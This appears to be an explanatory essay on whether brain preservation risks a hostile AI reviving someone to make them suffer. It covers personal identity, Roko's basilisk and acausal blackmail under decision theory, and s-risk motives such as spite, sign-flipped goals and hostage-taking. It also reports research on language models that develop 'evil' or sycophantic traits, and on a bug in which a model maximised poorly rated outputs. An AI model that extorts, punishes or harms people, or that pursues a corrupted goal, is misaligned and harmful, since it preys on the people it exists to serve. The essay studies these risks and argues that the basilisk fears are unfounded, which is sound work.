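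This rests on the principle that no psychological state rules out future pain, except one, such as unconsciousness, in which a person can't feel pain. Severe pain hardly depends on a person's beliefs or character, so changing them beforehand gives no comfort. By contrast, someone who is terrified of heights has little reason to dread standing on a mountain tomorrow if he will have lost that terror by then.

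An obvious reply is that some of these versions are borderline cases, with no fact about whether the person in pain is A. Williams thinks this leaves A with no fitting way to feel about the pain. If one of five people is going to be hurt, each can be partly afraid, because either he will be hurt or he won't. But if there is no fact about whether the person in pain is A, he can't even think about the pain properly. If he imagines feeling it, he assumes that it will be his, and if he decides that he can't imagine feeling it, he assumes that it won't. People also can't settle the question by convention, as lawyers might settle who owns a piece of property after a strange series of changes, since a decision by others to call someone else "A" gives A no reason to stop being afraid.

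Williams ends by saying it is not at all clear to him which choice would be wise. He tentatively suggests that if A is selfish, A should direct the pain to the person with B's body rather than the person with A's, but Williams calls this risky.

If Williams is right, memory loss would not protect someone whose own brain a hostile AI had revived. In Story's example, a person revived with severe dementia from brain damage would still be the same person. But Williams's second story involves one continuing brain throughout. None of Clara's brain continues in the simulation, so his argument gives her no reason to expect to feel its pain. The bodily view that his argument supports implies she would not feel it.

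### The psychological reply

Parfit points out that defenders of the psychological view can accept that A survives total amnesia, because his character, beliefs and desires may continue without his memories. They disagree with Williams only when those other psychological connections are lost too.

Parfit then imagines having a surgeon replace his memories and character with Napoleon's in many tiny steps. No single step seems large enough to end his existence, but this doesn't show that he survives them all. The same reasoning would show that one grain of sand is a heap, because removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range, "Will that person be me?" is an empty question, like asking whether people who revive a club after several years have restarted the old club or founded a new one. Once we know everything about the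 members, meetings and rules, there is no further fact about whether it is the same club.

He also applies the argument to physical continuity. Surgeons replace 1% of his cells with exact duplicates, then 50%, then 99%, and his psychology never changes. If small steps prove survival, these cases suggest that survival doesn't require physical continuity. In a final range of cases, the surgeons change his cells and psychology together, until the person who wakes up has Greta Garbo's body and memories and none of his. It is very hard to believe that he would survive this, even though each step is as small as before.

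This weakens any inference from a series of small changes, but it does not refute Williams's case. He uses only six versions and gives a separate reason for each move between them. Parfit admits that his own answer is very hard to believe when the question is whether you are about to be in pain. Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* later revived the idea that self-interested concern requires physical continuity, and *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013) challenged Williams's argument. While the question is open, relying on memory loss for protection would be unwise.

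### The dilemma about copies

The table applies these views to three kinds of revival, and shows when Clara would have a reason to fear for herself.

| View | Simulation built from records | Scan of a preserved brain, run as software | Repaired brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | No | No | Yes |
| Psychological continuity through the brain | No | No | Yes, if enough of her mind survives |
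| Psychological continuity through any reliable cause | Only if the records hold enough of her | Yes, if the scan is good enough | Yes, if enough of her mind survives |
| Parfit | To the extent that it is linked to her | About as much as for her own future, if exact | Yes, if the links survive |
| Turchin | Yes, if it is close enough | Yes, if it is close enough | Yes, if it is close enough |

Anyone who wants to become unrecoverable for fear of simulations therefore faces a dilemma. Suppose the simulation is not Clara and has no link to her that matters for self-interest. Its suffering would then matter morally, as a stranger's would, but would not be part of her future. She has good reason to want nobody to build it, but making herself harder to copy would not make her own future safer. It would also do little for others, because an AI that wanted victims could invent them.

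Now suppose any good enough copy is Clara. An ordinary burial removes one source of information about her but leaves her messages and other people's memories of her. An earlier death would leave them too, and she would lose the rest of her life.

This second part of the dilemma shows that refusing preservation can't guarantee safety, but not that refusing makes no difference. A copy has to be accurate enough to count as Clara, and records may never contain enough detail to make one. If they don't, a preserved brain could be the only realistic way to bring her back, even if a copy can be the same person.

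### If only a preserved brain would do

Some people hold this middle position because they think the brain itself has to continue. Others accept that a copy would be the same person but think only a brain holds enough information to make one. Either way, refusing preservation after a natural death does what its defenders want, because a hostile AI might build something that talked like Clara but could not make her suffer.

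Refusal would also prevent every benign revival. In the example of the million invented futures, a woman who accepted preservation had 900 benign revivals and 100 hostile ones. If she declined it without objecting to being rebuilt, 450 and 50 remained, all of them from her records. Let $p$ be her confidence that a model built from records would be her, and assume that she would certainly survive in a repaired brain. After refusing, she should expect

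$$450p \text{ benign revivals and } 50p \text{ hostile ones.}$$

If she is sure that such a model would be her, these are 450 and 50. If she gives it a 20% chance, they fall to 90 and 10, and if she is sure that it would not be her, both are zero. In each case refusal removes the same proportion of good and bad revivals, $1 - p/2$, where $p$ is the chance she gives that the model would be her. Greater doubt about copies means that refusal prevents more bad revivals but also more good ones, so she can't use that doubt to decide whether to refuse.

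The type of preservation can matter too. On the bodily view, scanning a preserved brain and running it as software would create someone else, so only physical repair would put Clara at risk or give her another life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who hold that a person is a whole living organism accept that she would not go with her brain if surgeons transplanted it into another body. They might therefore say that reviving a preserved head with a new body would not bring Clara back.

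None of these versions gives her a reason to die sooner, because an ordinary burial at 85 leaves no more of her brain to revive than an earlier one would.

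## Would a future AI gain by threatening people in the past?

A hostile AI that could bring Clara back would still need a reason to make her suffer. One suggested reason is that the prospect of suffering might change what people do now, before the AI exists. This would be an acausal threat, meant to work only because the target predicts the threatener, with no message or other causal influence passing between them. The target would have to imagine the AI, guess what it would demand and conclude that it would punish a refusal.

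### What Roko argued

Roko's 2010 post was about an AI with good intentions. Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligence should aim at whatever humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI could prevent a great deal of suffering, so the sooner it existed the better. Roko argued that it might therefore commit to punishing people who had known about threats to humanity's survival and had not given all their spare income to reducing them. If people foresaw this, they would give more, and the good future would become more likely. He expected the AI to concentrate on people who had thought about the argument, since only they could foresee the punishment.

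Roko thought the punishment would be unjust, and concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasoned like this, because it would harm the people whose values it was meant to serve. His conclusion is often misreported as advice to obey the AI. Others named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument was supposed to put a person at risk.

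Commenters objected that the AI would gain nothing. By the time it existed, people would already have given or not given, and punishing them would use up resources without changing that. Yudkowsky replied angrily before he deleted the post, and many readers took this to mean that he believed the argument. He later said that he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that some other version of the idea might be harmful and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. A 2014 Slate article called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time and claimed that some of the forum's members believed in it. The only evidence for such claims was the deletion and the ban. A forum user known as Gwern said that only a few people there seemed to take the basilisk very seriously.

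### Newcomb's problem

Roko's argument depends on an unusual theory of rational choice, because on the standard theory a future AI cannot influence the past. The difference is usually explained with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares describe a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

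According to causal decision theory, the standard academic view, an agent should choose the action with the best effects. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way, so a causal reasoner takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent usually leaves with only $1,000.

On logical decision theories, an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. Functional decision theory is one of them. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sum it up as choosing how you would like every instance of your decision function to behave. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so the agent expects the prediction to match the choice. Taking only the opaque box is then worth

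$$0.99 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$990{,}000,$$

and taking both is worth

$$0.01 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + \$1{,}000 = \$11{,}000.$$

The agent takes one box and usually leaves rich, without any signal having to travel back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7,336, the other will too.

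This kind of reasoning could, in principle, give a later agent a motive to carry out a threat. Suppose Alice has an exact copy of the program that will one day run an agent called Bob. She can see that Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Her prediction and Bob's behaviour come from the same program, so Bob can reason that his policy determines what she predicts, and therefore whether she pays. If Bob reasons causally, he will see that Alice made her choice long ago and that punishing her would gain him nothing, so he won't do it. Alice can see this in the program too. In Roko's argument, ordinary people are in Alice's position, although none of them has the program.

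### Two cases of blackmail

Taking predictions into account can also help an agent resist blackmail. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her target $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program to publish it, and once the program starts, only a $1,000 payment from the target within 24 hours will stop it. She does not want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay.

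A causal reasoner who receives the blackmail letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer knows this in advance, so she starts the program. An agent that follows functional decision theory instead compares the policies of paying and refusing. If its policy is to pay, it will receive the letter and lose $1,000, but if its policy is to refuse, a blackmailer who predicts perfectly will never start the program.

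The agent may still refuse if the blackmailer sometimes mispredicts. Let $e$ be the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing costs $e \times \$1{,}000{,}000$ on average, and paying costs $1,000, so refusing is better whenever $e$ is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, the average loss from refusing is $900, and the agent refuses even after receiving the letter. At 0.11%, the loss would be $1,100, and the agent would pay. (The paper prints 0.011%, which looks like a slip, since the loss would then be only $110.) So under functional decision theory, whether an agent should refuse a threat depends on how reliably refusing prevents it.

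*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a harder case, called retro blackmail. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He is cautious and will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this. After he has obtained the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it could never pay.

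A causal reasoner would decline to rewrite itself, because it believes that nothing it does now can affect what the researcher predicts from its old code. If he is going to release the virus anyway, the AI would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million. If it is certain that he will predict payment, it would even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A logical reasoner notices that the old code describes an agent facing this decision, so the researcher will have predicted whatever it decides now. It therefore rewrites itself, and he does not release the virus.

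Both cases show how a predictable refusal can make blackmail unprofitable. They give less support to the idea that a future AI could threaten us, because in each case the blackmailer studies the target first and acts before the payment is made. Roko's AI would arrive after its targets had made their choices, and would depend on them having predicted it.

### When does a threat pay?

A small model with invented numbers makes the AI's incentives easier to see. Suppose a threat gains the AI 10 if the target yields, and carrying it out costs the AI 1 if the target refuses. If the chance of yielding is $p$, a policy of threatening and following through is worth

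$$10p - (1 - p) = 11p - 1.$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $1/11$, or about 9%. Against someone who will predictably refuse, $p$ is zero and the policy loses 1 every time.

Timing makes the threat even less attractive to an AI that reasons causally. Once the AI exists, the people who were going to yield have done so, and it already has whatever they gave. Punishing a refuser then lowers its payoff by 1 compared with doing nothing. This holds for any $p$, so the AI would not punish refusers even if nearly everyone had yielded.

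A superintelligence might lose very little by punishing people. If it lost 0.001 instead of 1, it would gain on average from a threat once the chance of the target yielding passed about 1 in 10,000. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a 2026 LessWrong post that sets out objections to each of the standard replies, similarly suggests that the AI could limit its losses by punishing people in only a few of the possible worlds where it exists. But this would also weaken the threat, since a target would face a much smaller chance of punishment. Smaller losses also wouldn't make the AI gain anything from people who refuse.

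### Bluffing is cheaper

The model assumes that people would respond to what the AI was really going to do. But an AI that wanted people to yield would do best if they believed its threat and it never had to follow through. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2014 statement that Raemon (2023) quotes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, an introduction for worried forum users.

Suppose 100 people think about the threat and 20 of them yield. The first two rows of the table compare a bluff with a real threat that gets the same response. The last two show how many people would have to yield to a real threat for it to beat the bluff.

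| Policy | People who yield | Gain | Cost of punishing the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 20 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Real threat | 20 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Real threat | 27 | 270 | 73 | 197 |
| Real threat | 28 | 280 | 72 | 208 |

For the AI to gain from carrying out its threat, at least eight more people would have to yield than if it were bluffing. That could happen only if people could tell a real threat from a bluff. If nobody can, the same people yield either way, and carrying out the threat only wastes resources. Using fewer resources for punishment would reduce the waste but would not produce a gain.

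This also answers a commenter on Raemon's post, who asked why an AI would not punish people if doing so even slightly raised the chance that they would cooperate. Punishment would raise that chance only for people who could tell in advance whether the AI would carry it out.

As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody on Earth could have made themselves a target for an acausal threat from a future AI, even by trying. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two agents can cooperate safely if each knows enough about how the other thinks. That takes very strong knowledge, because each would like to defect while the other cooperates in the belief that both will. In an acausal threat, the AI "defects" by not punishing anyone. Raemon adds that vaguely imagining a future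 AI is nothing like modelling one in enough detail to make a specific deal with it.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that this requirement is too strict. On its account, nearly all of a superintelligence's mind would have no bearing on whether it punished people, so a person might need to understand only one short piece of reasoning, and people can follow the argument for the basilisk. But that argument is consistent with both an AI that punishes and an AI that bluffs. A person would need to know what the AI does after considering the argument, and that depends on everything else it knows and wants. The post accepts that if the AI could see a reason to discard the argument, any human who found it convincing would have been mistaken.

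One commenter on that post suggested the stricter test of writing a program for an agent that reasons its way into being vulnerable to acausal blackmail, then checking whether each step is rational. Someone who has only followed a verbal argument has not come close to doing this.

### Could the AI commit itself first?

An AI that does not yet exist cannot show anyone today that it has bound itself to punish refusers. Like Schelling's general, it would need the other side to notice the commitment, even if it made that commitment before considering how they would respond.

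A causal reasoner also seems to have no reason to adopt this commitment. Soares and Fallenstein found that such an AI would want to rewrite itself to do better when others predict its behaviour, but only in situations that begin after the rewrite. It could expect to gain by becoming an agent that keeps its word in future deals, but not by adopting a policy towards people who had already made their choices. A forum user made much the same argument in an exchange about acausal extortion.

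*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that an AI might use a logical theory and care about how many possible worlds contain an AI like itself. That is conceivable, so the argument about causal reasoners does not cover every AI. Such an AI would still have to gain more from real threats than from bluffs, and would still lose by threatening people who refuse.

Yudkowsky has also explained how a rational agent could respond to someone who commits first. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one insists on $6 or nothing for either of them. If the other thinks $5 is fair, she can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than

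$$\frac{5}{6} \times \$6 = \$5,$$

so insisting on more than a fair share gains nothing, however early the person commits to it. Roko's AI would have no fair claim on anyone's money or work, so the equivalent response is to refuse.

But people are not programs that can rewrite themselves, and a frightened person may doubt that they could keep such a resolution. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* goes further and suggests that it may be too late for anyone who has already thought about the argument in depth. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent that follows functional decision theory needs no earlier vow, because it can adopt the best policy at the moment of choice. Humans are not ideal agents of that kind, but the AI would gain only from what people did, so it would gain no more from a frightened person who does nothing than from a calm one. Someone who has already acted out of fear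 can stop even if they still feel uncertain.

### The critics of functional decision theory

Many academic philosophers reject the theory that makes refusing blackmail look rational. Schwarz (2018) explains why in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He imagines someone who can keep a ruinous indiscretion secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. They will never be in a similar position again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks it would be "insane" not to pay. The person might have avoided blackmail by being someone who refuses, but they are already being blackmailed and cannot change that.

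He also doubts that agents who follow functional decision theory do better overall. They are less likely to be blackmailed, but they do much worse when they are. A causal reasoner can get the same protection by caring about things other than money. If a target is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, refusing is the best choice even under causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who knows this won't threaten them.

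He also objects that, to compare two options, the agent has to suppose that its decision function gives an output it does not give, which is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. In ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the theory needs another way of working out what would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they don't have a full account of one.

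In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that the theory breaks a basic rule, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, because it sometimes requires an agent to take the worse option when the agent knows for certain what each option will bring. He also thinks the theory is deeply indeterminate because it depends on whether two systems are running the same algorithm, and there may be no precise fact about that.

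*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, also defends the theory. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the two sides have reached an impasse because neither will give up its intuitions about cases like Schwarz's.

Someone worried about the basilisk does not need to wait for them to agree. The table shows what an AI could gain by following through on a threat.

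| How the AI reasons | Target who would refuse | Target who would yield to a threat they knew was real |
|---|---|---|
| Causally | Nothing | Nothing |
| By a logical decision theory | Nothing | Possibly something, if the target can tell the threat from a bluff |

The remaining case combines an AI that uses a logical theory with a person who would pay a blackmailer, as Schwarz would. His view gives this person less protection than Yudkowsky's does. But Schwarz's example has a real blackmailer, a demand for $1 and a known consequence, and a person who imagines a future AI has none of these. Paying the $1 does not commit anyone to obeying a threat that nobody has made. Schwarz's mathematical objection also makes the basilisk less believable, because nobody could confidently predict an AI's behaviour from a theory that still lacks a way to do the calculation.

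### Rival AIs would want opposite things

Even someone determined to obey would have to know what the AI wanted. One forum user pointed out that two possible AIs might each want to exist and hate each other. If one would punish people for failing to help it, the other could punish them for helping its rival. Making one AI more likely makes others less likely, so any act of obedience could offend a different AI. Ignoring them all at least avoids rewarding whichever one threatens most. The user compared giving in to paying danegeld, the money English kings paid Viking raiders, which gave the raiders a reason to come back.

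The most obvious answer is that the demands are not equally likely. Almost any AI with goals would have some reason to want to exist, whereas an AI that punished people for helping to create it seems stranger. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that AIs clever enough to threaten people across time should also be clever enough to cooperate with one another, so they might agree on a single demand. This is a fair reply to the claim that the threats cancel out exactly, but it doesn't tell a person which AI their actions would help. AIs with different goals would still disagree about which of them should exist. If they could reach agreements this easily, they might also agree to forbid extortion.

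In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) thinks that something like this is likely. He has proved theorems about when agents can cooperate by reasoning about each other, and he believes that, on careful reasoning, thinking about acausal trade poses no powerful danger. He argues that general norms should matter more than the private bargains of the usual story, in which one civilisation simulates another to strike a deal with it. His reason is that short proofs about what others would agree to take far less computation than simulations, and also make it possible to reason about what a great many civilisations would accept.

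He expects those norms to include respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means not crossing it without the consent of whoever is on the other side. Threatening someone to control what they do would clearly violate such a norm.

Critch does not think an AI would automatically discover or obey these norms, any more than people always obey theirs. Wei Dai, who developed an early logical decision theory, raised another doubt in the comments. If most civilisations lose control of their AIs, as he thinks ours may, most parties to any such agreement could be AIs that nobody intended to build. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that superintelligences might have norms for one another that leave us out, as people leave animals out of most of their agreements.

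These are good reasons not to rely on norms for protection. The case against the basilisk doesn't depend on norms, because an AI without them would still lose by punishing people who refuse, and bluffing would still take fewer resources. One commenter on Raemon's post agreed that extortion probably doesn't work between AIs and humans, but worried about future AIs extorting one another. That is a problem for AI designers, and obeying an imagined AI wouldn't solve it.

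### Ignoring a threat and reacting to it

The model also suggests an inference about self-harm that Yudkowsky, Soares and Critch do not draw themselves. A person loses nothing by ignoring an acausal threat. If they hear the argument and get on with their life, the AI gains nothing and has no reason to devote resources to them. Harming oneself because of the threat would already be letting an AI that does not exist govern one's conduct.

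Self-harm would not make a person safer either. It would not remove their records, and it would cause definite harm to avoid a punishment that the AI has no reason to carry out. An AI that punished people despite gaining nothing would have some other motive, and giving in to an imagined demand would not protect anyone from such an AI.

A person may still refuse preservation after a natural death for reasons like Muehlhauser's, which do not involve a threat and which the basilisk does not strengthen.

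Raemon writes that the forum's moderators hear from someone new who is worried about this about once a month, and that more explanation rarely settles the matter. People answer one objection, then think of another, and stay anxious. Raemon also knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously, and they aren't worried about extortion and mostly get on with their daily lives. For those who are anxious, Raemon's first guesses at what might help include sleep, exercise, another interesting topic to think about, and one or two proper conversations with a friend, preferably face to face. A therapist can help with the anxiety without knowing any decision theory. If the fear brings thoughts of suicide, you can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, at any hour.

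## How likely is hostile revival, and how should it be weighed?

An AI that gained nothing from acausal threats could still harm someone it had revived. Writers on s-risks describe four other motives: cruelty that people build into an AI or pass on to it, research on past humans, a goal that is almost right, and hostage-taking in a conflict between AIs. For someone considering preservation, it matters whether a motive would give an AI a reason to revive them in particular. McKenzie argued that if any mind would serve the AI's purpose, creating a new one would take fewer resources than reviving an old one.

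### Whom would each motive need?

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, calls an agent spiteful if it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least in some conditions. A generally spiteful AI could target anyone. A vengeful one would look for whoever it thought had wronged it or broken some norm, and someone who died long before it existed is an unlikely target. Spite towards a group is harder to dismiss, because a future ideology might condemn everyone who lived in this century, and preserved people would be among the few still within reach.

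A cruel person in control of a powerful AI could have any of these motives. DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that sadism tends to go with traits such as narcissism and Machiavellianism, so people who enjoy harming others may be unusually good at gaining power. But most of a ruler's enemies would be alive, and a ruler who simply enjoyed cruelty would not need to revive the dead.

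Research could cause suffering even if the researchers were not cruel. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that an AI might simulate conscious humans to study their psychology, then delete them. Invented people would be enough for most of this work. Story's researchers need someone who remembers the past, so preserved people would be more useful to them, though one preserved person might do as well as another. These researchers would also have no reason to cause more suffering than their work involved, or to continue once they had their answers.

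The post that opens *Recreational Cryonics* adds idle curiosity to the list. Its author imagines an AI that carries out every thought experiment people have ever recorded, and estimates the work as

$$10^{10} \text{ people} \times 10^{3} \text{ ideas} \times 10^{30} \text{ operations} = 10^{43} \text{ operations}.$$

A 10,000-tonne computer working far below the physical limits could finish the computation in a second, so the amount of computing required would not deter the AI. But almost no thought experiment requires a particular dead person, and one commenter expected an AI to find copies of itself much more interesting than humans.

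An odder danger is that developers trying to make an AI good could give it a goal that is almost right. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, supposes that developers give an AI an exact description, $V$, of everything people value, so that an AI maximising $V$ would make the future as good as it could. A stray minus sign would instead produce an AI that maximises $-V$ and makes the future as bad as it can. A harmless version of this has already happened. According to DiGiovanni, a bug at OpenAI led a language model to maximise the outputs that people rated poorly, which the researchers wanted to minimise.

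One apparent remedy is to give the AI the goal

$$U = V + W,$$

where $W$ treats the appearance of a certain meaningless string on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with harmless slips of paper. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail. The AI could work out that nobody would have any reason to print the string if $W$ were not in its goal, and would leave $W$ out when it designed a successor. He would prefer early AIs to contain no full description of human values, and especially none of what people fear more than death. A flipped sign would then point to nothing worse than extinction.

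Sotala and Gloor worry about a subtler mistake, in which an AI learns human values from history and takes the wrong ones seriously. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI with inverted values could create new victims instead of reviving anyone, but one that shared most of our values might revive preserved people because it cared about them, and then treat them badly by mistake. Such care is probably the motive most likely to single out preserved people. It is also the closest to benign revival, and many such mistakes would make people's lives worse without trapping them in those lives.

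In the hostage scenario, an AI creates suffering minds, or threatens to, to pressure another AI that cares about suffering. This is ordinary extortion, since both AIs exist and can communicate. DiGiovanni notes that carrying out such a threat leaves everyone worse off, which gives the AIs a reason to settle, although rational parties still sometimes go to war. New minds would normally make equally good hostages, so a preserved person would matter only if the other AI had some special commitment to them, such as a promise to protect everyone in storage.

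| Motive | Who would serve | When a preserved person might matter |
|---|---|---|
| General cruelty | Anyone | No special reason |
| Revenge | Whoever the reviver blames | If the reviver blames their whole generation |
| Research on the past | Someone who lived then | If records and living people can't answer the question |
| An almost-right goal | Anyone, if the goal is simply inverted | If the AI set out to help preserved people |
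| Hostages | Anyone the other AI cares about | If the other AI has promised to protect them |

### What has to go wrong

A motive is only one part of the danger. For a preserved person to end up in a trap situation, all of the following have to happen:

1. Preservation keeps enough of the brain, and storage lasts until someone can revive it.
2. Someone hostile or careless gains control of the brain.
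3. They have a use for human minds that involves severe suffering.
4. They choose this person, although they could create someone new.
5. The one who wakes is the same person.
6. Nobody ends the suffering, and the person cannot leave.

If $p_1$ is the chance of the first step, $p_2$ the chance of the second given the first, and so on, the chance of the whole sequence is

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6.$$

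With an invented figure of 10% for every step, the result is one in a million. With 30%, it is about 1 in 1,400. Estimates that differ by a factor of three at each step differ by a factor of 729 overall, so nobody can offer a trustworthy figure.

A long enough list of steps can make almost anything look improbable, especially if someone treats dependent steps as independent. An AI that had seized a brain bank would probably have some use for the brains, so step 3 is more likely once step 2 has happened. Having several possible motives also raises the total probability, but four motives with a one-in-a-million chance each add up to at most four in a million.

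People disagree most about the third step. Most possible AIs might have no interest in humans, but a commenter on *Recreational Cryonics* objected that the AIs people are likely to build are not a random sample of them. Companies train AIs on human writing to do things for humans, so a badly designed one might well have a goal that involves us. That is a good reason not to treat the third step as negligible, although wanting people to suffer is much more specific than having a goal that involves them.

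An average can also mislead when the estimates differ this much, as Bates argues about AI catastrophe in general in *Dissolving AI Risk*. His best estimate of the risk from an out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but he prefers to say that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. If someone thinks two models of hostile revival are equally plausible, and one puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in a billion, the average is about 1 in 2,000, nearly all of it from the first model. An expected-value calculation still needs that average, but here the average mostly reflects how much the person trusts the more frightening model.

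### What the surveys asked about

The best-known figures on very bad AI outcomes are about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. When organisers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event, the mean was 50.5%, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

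*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites another result from 2023, in which 38% of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. It also quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%.

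For the most recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual, and gave 5 of them more than a 10% chance even with practical countermeasures. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction and has nothing to do with revival.

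Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics of such surveys think speculation about the far future draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That complaint does not establish that the estimates are too high, but the gap between 5% and 50% shows how much the estimates depend on who answers.

None of these figures estimates suffering after revival, and a high chance of extinction doesn't imply a high chance of such suffering. If an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to refill the liquid nitrogen, so most preserved people would stay dead. Someone who comes to think extinction is more likely should therefore expect fewer benign revivals, but not necessarily more hostile ones.

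The literature on suffering itself offers arguments instead of survey results. Sotala and Gloor think s-risks are about as probable as extinction. DiGiovanni thinks the worst of them are much less likely. Yudkowsky agrees with DiGiovanni, because most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to kill people as a side effect, while a fate worse than death requires an AI that singles out what people most want to avoid. He still thinks designers should work to make such outcomes even less likely.

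Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Sotala and Gloor count worker programs that feel pain and animals in simulations of evolution as s-risks, and neither involves reviving a dead person. So even if they are right about s-risks, hostile revival could be a tiny part of the total.

### Is there malice in current models?

Current AI models can behave badly in ways that sound personal. PC Gamer reported on a paper from a research programme at Anthropic, which found that the characters language models adopt can unexpectedly develop traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. "Evil" here means a general way of behaving, not hostility towards a particular person. The researchers also suggested that deliberately inducing the trait during training might make a model less evil in the end.

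DiGiovanni gives Bing's chatbot as an example of a system that seemed vengeful, and thinks such behaviour may come from imitating people. But a chatbot's hostile reply to a user is weak evidence of a grudge that would outlast the conversation. In the OpenAI bug, the model pursued bad ratings because its training rewarded them, not out of hostility towards the people who gave them.

These cases show that training can produce motives nobody intended, but none of them shows a model that wants to harm a particular person as an end in itself. This is only modestly reassuring, because a superintelligence could differ greatly from any current system, and an AI that wished someone no harm could still hurt them if they were in the way of its task.

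Macé and colleagues explain how real spite could arise. Training might reward an AI for being known to retaliate even when doing so harms its own interests, since others would then give in to it. If developers keep only the agent that scores highest in a group, an agent can win by harming the others. An AI could also copy vengeful people in its training data, or learn a sensible rule about punishment and apply it far too widely. Developers could reduce some of this pressure by scoring agents on their own performance instead of their rank, and by removing vengeful examples from the data. Macé and colleagues are not confident that this would work on an AI whose goals had already gone wrong, but they think some of these measures would require few resources.

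### An example that turns on one number

If someone did have reliable probabilities, the usual way to use them would be to calculate expected value, by multiplying how good or bad each outcome is by its probability and adding the results. The following example uses invented numbers and concerns only whether to arrange preservation after a natural death.

Of 1,000 people who choose preservation, 30 wake to a benign revival (3%), one wakes to a hostile revival (0.1%), and the other 969 never wake. Each benign revival counts as a gain of 1. Burial counts as zero, assuming it prevents both kinds of revival, and the cost of preservation is ignored.

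| How bad a hostile revival is, compared with how good a benign one is | Total gain | Total loss | Preservation compared with burial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| 100 times | 30 | 100 | −70 |

With the same probabilities, preservation is clearly better at a weight of 10 and burial is clearly better at 100. The better choice changes at a weight of 30.

Nobody can measure that weight. Researchers could ask people which trade-offs they would accept, but nobody has lived through either outcome, and the answers would depend on how long and how intense people imagined each to be. Answers could also change with mood, so a frightened person might say 100 one night and 10 a month later.

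The example has no bearing on whether to go on living. Burial counts as zero because the person's natural life is already over. Ending a life early would take away years that the table doesn't count, and would give no more protection than declining preservation does.

### If no amount of good could make up for it

Some people would reject both 10 and 100 as too low. On the strongest suffering-focused views, preventing extreme suffering takes priority over everything else, including any amount of happiness. The weight is then effectively infinite, so any added chance of a hostile revival rules out preservation. Sotala and Gloor connect this idea to the widespread belief that no number of minor pains could add up to something worse than torture. Milder views count suffering more heavily than happiness, which amounts to choosing a high weight in the example.

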